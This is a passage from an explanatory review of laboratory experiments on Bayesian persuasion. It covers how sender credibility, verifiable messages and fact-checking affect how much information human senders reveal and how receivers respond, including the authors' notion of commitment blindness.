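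### How much information senders sent

Fréchette and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the receiver's guess. It is 1 if every guess is right and 0 if the guesses are unrelated to the colour. Let α be the share of red balls for which he guesses red, β the corresponding share of blue balls, P the overall share of red guesses and μ the prior probability of red. The correlation is then

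(α − β) × √[μ(1 − μ) / (P(1 − P))].

Under full commitment, α is 1, β is 1/2, P is 2/3 and μ is 1/3, so the predicted correlation is 1/2.

Because real receivers make mistakes, a low correlation could be due to them rather than to the sender. The main measure therefore replaces the receiver with a hypothetical one who applies Bayes's rule perfectly to the mixture of official and revised reports. Senders revised their report only for the colour drawn, so the experimenters used the session average for the other colour.

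| Credibility | False messages possible, predicted | False messages possible, observed | Verifiable messages, predicted | Verifiable messages, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Credibility moved both columns in the predicted direction. The rise from 0.00 to 0.34 is 68 percent of the predicted change, but the fall from 0.90 to 0.77 is only 26 percent of it. The step from 0.85 to 0.77 was significant in only some of the tests that Fréchette and colleagues ran.

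The theory fails most at full credibility, where it predicts that verifiability should not matter. The correlation was 0.77 when senders could not lie and 0.34 when they could, a difference that Fréchette and colleagues call the information gap.

Whether senders who could lie revealed too little depends on the measure. A second measure is the average posterior probability of red when the ball is red minus the average when it is blue. For these senders, the theory predicts 0.25 at credibilities of both 0.8 and 1, and the observed values were 0.24 and 0.30. The two measures can disagree when senders differ widely. If a third of senders told the whole truth and the rest revealed nothing, both measures would be 0.33, which is below the prediction on the first measure and above it on the second. Some senders were in fact very informative and others nearly uninformative, which the averages don't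 show.

### Going back on the official report

The clearest support for the theory comes from senders with a credibility of 0.8, because each of them chose both an official report and a revision. When they could lie, the correlation fell from 0.43 in the official report to 0.02 in the revision, almost entirely because they reported blue balls as red after promising to report them as blue. When messages were verifiable, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because senders showed red balls that they had promised to hide.

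The revisions were close to the predicted values of 0 and 1. The official reports were further from their equilibrium values, which were about 0.60 when senders could lie and 0.71 when messages were verifiable. People exploited a known colour well but were less good at designing a rule in advance.

Senders with a credibility of 0.2 behaved similarly. Those who could lie announced reports with a correlation of 0.48, then revised them so that the correlation fell to 0.00. Any level of honesty in the announcement is consistent with the theory here, because no announcement can persuade the receiver. In their revisions, senders reported 64 percent of blue balls as red, but they truthfully reported 24 percent as blue and left the rest blank. They reported 89 percent of red balls as red, so a receiver who heard "red" should have put the probability of red at about 0.41, too low to justify guessing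 red.

### How receivers used the official report

A sensible receiver should rely on the official report when credibility is high and largely ignore it when credibility is low. Fréchette and colleagues tested this using rounds in which the sender could lie but had announced a report that was at least 95 percent truthful about each colour. When credibility was 1, receivers guessed red for about 76 percent of the red balls and 6 percent of the blue ones. When it was 0.2, they guessed red for 39 percent of the red balls and 19 percent of the blue ones. Receivers trusted nearly identical announcements much less when the sender could usually change the message. When messages were verifiable, receivers also responded strongly to what a blank message meant under the official report if credibility was 1, but only weakly if it was 0.2.

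However, receivers did not discount messages enough. At a credibility of 0.2, a receiver facing an equilibrium sender who can lie should never guess red. Some receivers in this treatment behaved roughly as Bayes's rule requires, and the rest were too gullible.

Receivers also made mistakes when they did not have to infer the sender's intentions. In an extra treatment with full credibility and only two messages, "red" and "blue", some receivers guessed blue even after nearly conclusive evidence of red. The wording of the message also influenced them when it should not have. When the posterior probability of red was at least 0.5, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" but 38 percent if it was "blue".

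The receivers still behaved in an orderly way, in that each seemed to have a personal threshold and guessed red when the posterior was above it. In the two-message treatment, such thresholds explained every guess for 46 percent of receivers, and more than four in five guesses for 89 percent. About a quarter had thresholds within 5 percentage points of what a Bayesian would have shown in the same rounds. Others required much stronger evidence or accepted much weaker evidence.

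These differences change the sender's best strategy. A posterior of exactly 0.5 persuades every receiver in the theory but only some real ones, so she does better by being more truthful than the theory recommends. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that a fully bound sender's best reply to the actual receivers has a correlation of 0.60 if she can lie and 0.75 if she cannot. She would earn the least by revealing nothing, more by telling the whole truth, and the most by concealing part of it, as in the theory.

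Receivers' mistakes therefore explain at most 35 percent of the information gap. They also don't explain why the correlation was 0.34 when senders could lie, since senders would have raised it above 0.50 by best responding to these receivers.

### Commitment blindness

Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap to senders who behave as if they could not commit at all, which they call commitment blindness. Such a sender announces in her official report what she would say after seeing the ball. If she can lie, she announces that she will always say "red", so the receiver learns nothing from her message. If her messages are verifiable, she announces that she will show every red ball and send a blank message for every blue one, so he can always infer the color. This mistake lowers the correlation when senders can lie and raises it when messages are verifiable.

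To find these senders, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort pairs of official and revised reports into four groups by similarity. They did this for the two treatments with a credibility of 0.8, the high-credibility treatments that let them compare a sender's choices with and without commitment.

| Behaviour at a credibility of 0.8 | Share of strategies if lies are possible | Correlation | Share of strategies if messages are verifiable | Correlation |
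|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to equilibrium | 46% | 0.51 | 23% | 0.57 |
| Commitment-blind | 30% | 0.01 | 33% | 0.94 |
| Mildly averse to lying | 9% | 0.64 | 22% | 0.93 |
| Revises as predicted but conceals too little in the official report | None | None | 22% | 0.89 |
| No clear pattern | 15% | 0.20 | None | None |

The groups reflect lasting differences between people. A typical sender's choices fell into the same group more than 80 percent of the time.

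Lying aversion, a common explanation for surprising honesty in cheap-talk experiments, cannot explain the information gap. A sender who hated lying would announce a truthful report when false messages were possible, which would push the correlation above the prediction, but the observed correlation was below it. Generosity towards the receiver does not explain the gap either, because with full credibility, a commitment-blind sender who can lie gets her lowest available payoff, while a more informative report would earn more for both players.

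Fréchette and colleagues then estimated a quantal response equilibrium for the two treatments with full credibility. In this structural model, players make mistakes, but less often the more a mistake lowers their payoff, and they allow for each other's errors. Senders in the model choose among four representative reports taken from their own treatment's data. The simulated correlations were 0.72 with verifiable messages and 0.41 with possible lies, compared with the observed 0.77 and 0.34, so the model reproduces between 70 and 80 percent of the gap. Predicting new data would be stronger evidence, because the four reports already contain much of the difference between the treatments.

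The experiment does not show why some senders are commitment-blind. As Fréchette and colleagues acknowledge, these senders may misunderstand what commitment means or have wrong beliefs about how receivers will respond. The senders may also think first about the revision and copy it into the official report. Designing a rule for both colours is harder than choosing a message for one, and this may contribute too.

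Two extra treatments give some evidence on the role of difficulty. The two-message treatment described above was simpler for everybody. With 70 subjects, it gave a correlation of 0.41, higher than 0.34 but below the predicted 0.50. In the other treatment, with 72 subjects and full credibility, the receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so he needed a posterior of 3/4 to guess red. The sender's task was no harder to understand, but she had to be truthful about 5/6 of the blue balls instead of half. The difference between average posteriors rose, as predicted, but only from 0.30 to 0.42 rather than to 0.63. Some senders kept using reports that would have persuaded only a receiver with a lower threshold.

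### Predictions the treatments could not reach

When senders can lie, the theory predicts that persuasion collapses suddenly at a credibility of 1/2. Fréchette and colleagues tested no values near 1/2. They chose 0.8 because it is well above the 2/3 threshold for verifiable messages, and 0.2 for symmetry. Senders conveyed more at 0.8 than at 0.2, but a gradual rise between the two would fit the data as well as a jump. Even a sudden collapse would probably look gradual in averages, because real receivers have different thresholds.

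The experiment also could not detect productive mistrust, in which the receiver gains because a less credible sender has to be more truthful. When the receiver has only two possible guesses and the sender can lie, theory predicts that the receiver will be right two-thirds of the time at every level of credibility. A test would need to give the receiver at least one more action, like the small investment in the central bank example. In the treatments with verifiable messages, receivers can gain from lower credibility for a different reason. A sender who can revise her message is tempted to reveal the good news that her official report hides.

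### Experiments in which someone checks the message

When messages are verifiable in this experiment, senders cannot lie at all. In practice, checking is often costly or catches only some lies, and later experiments study these weaker forms of checking.

*Costly verification and commitment in persuasion* (Zhou 2023) combines costly verification with partial commitment by the sender. Making verification easier significantly improved communication when commitment was low but had little effect when it was high. Receivers responded to commitment less strongly than the theory predicts, which Zhou finds consistent with two familiar errors, underweighting the prior and adjusting too little to new evidence. Senders generally anticipated receivers' behaviour and chose the best response to it. Fréchette and colleagues' experiment gives a less favourable picture of senders, since about a third of strategies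 at a credibility of 0.8 made no use of commitment.

If a checker catches only some lies, a sender may lie more. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, analyse a fully committed sender whose false messages are flagged with a known probability. The urn with 30 red draws and 60 blue ones illustrates their argument. Without checking, the sender calls 30 blue draws red. If the checker flags a quarter of lies, she calls 40 blue draws red, and if it flags half, she calls all 60 red. In both cases 30 lies go undetected, and both players' payoffs are the same as without checking.

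Once the checker flags more than half of lies, she has no more blue balls to lie about, and better checking starts to hurt her. If it flags three quarters of lies, she can get at most 48 red guesses instead of 60. To get 48, she has to call 16 of the 30 red balls blue. These lies help her even though she wants red guesses, because a flagged "blue" proves that the ball is red, and an unflagged "blue" becomes just doubtful enough for the receiver to guess red.

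Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, tested this with the same urn and payoffs. They split 240 Utah State University students into four equal groups, in which a checker flagged false messages with probability 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent. Each student played 20 paid rounds in a fixed role, and senders were fully bound by their announced rules. Contrary to the theory, senders did not lie noticeably more when checking was more likely, so checking helped receivers.

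Samad and Rentschler say this is consistent with lying aversion, but they also suggest that senders may be less sophisticated than the theory assumes or may not expect receivers to follow Bayes's rule. Commitment blindness could contribute too, because a sender who already calls every blue ball red cannot do so more often. The group with a 75 percent chance of a flag is a weaker test of whether checking is useless, because checking at that level of reliability already benefits the receiver in Min and Ederer's model.

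In a later experiment, reported in *Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026), senders had to pay for accuracy. The 201 students played 20 rounds in which the state was equally likely to be red or blue. The sender chose how likely her message was to be true, from 50 to 100 percent. Accuracy of 75 percent cost her $2.50, and 100 percent cost $10. She earned $10 if the receiver endorsed the message. The receiver saw the accuracy she had chosen, and he gained $10 by endorsing a true message and lost $10 by endorsing a false one. The sender could not change the message afterwards, so the experiment tested full commitment with a price on information.

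In the treatments with fact-checking, each message had a 25 percent chance of being checked. If a checked message was false, the computer deleted it and the sender had to pay for a new one. A receiver who would normally require an accuracy of 75 percent should then accept about 69 percent, because some false messages never reach him. Senders should therefore buy less accuracy.

| Treatment | Average accuracy senders chose |
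|---|---|
| One sender, no checking | 74.3% |
| One sender, checking | 75.4% |
| Two competing senders, no checking | 81.1% |
| Two competing senders, checking | 78.7% |

With one sender, checking did not significantly change the accuracy she chose. Receivers still benefited, because the deletions raised the share of true messages they saw to about 80 percent. Competition clearly affected senders, since a receiver could endorse only one message and preferred the more accurate one. Rentschler and Samad conclude that checking weakens the effect of competition, but in their direct comparison the difference between 81.1 and 78.7 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

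In both fact-checking experiments, senders failed to offset the checks in the way the theory predicts. Neither experiment let the sender change her message after seeing the state. Min and Ederer predict that a sender with partial commitment can still offset some of the effect of checking, and that better lie detection can leave the receiver worse off.
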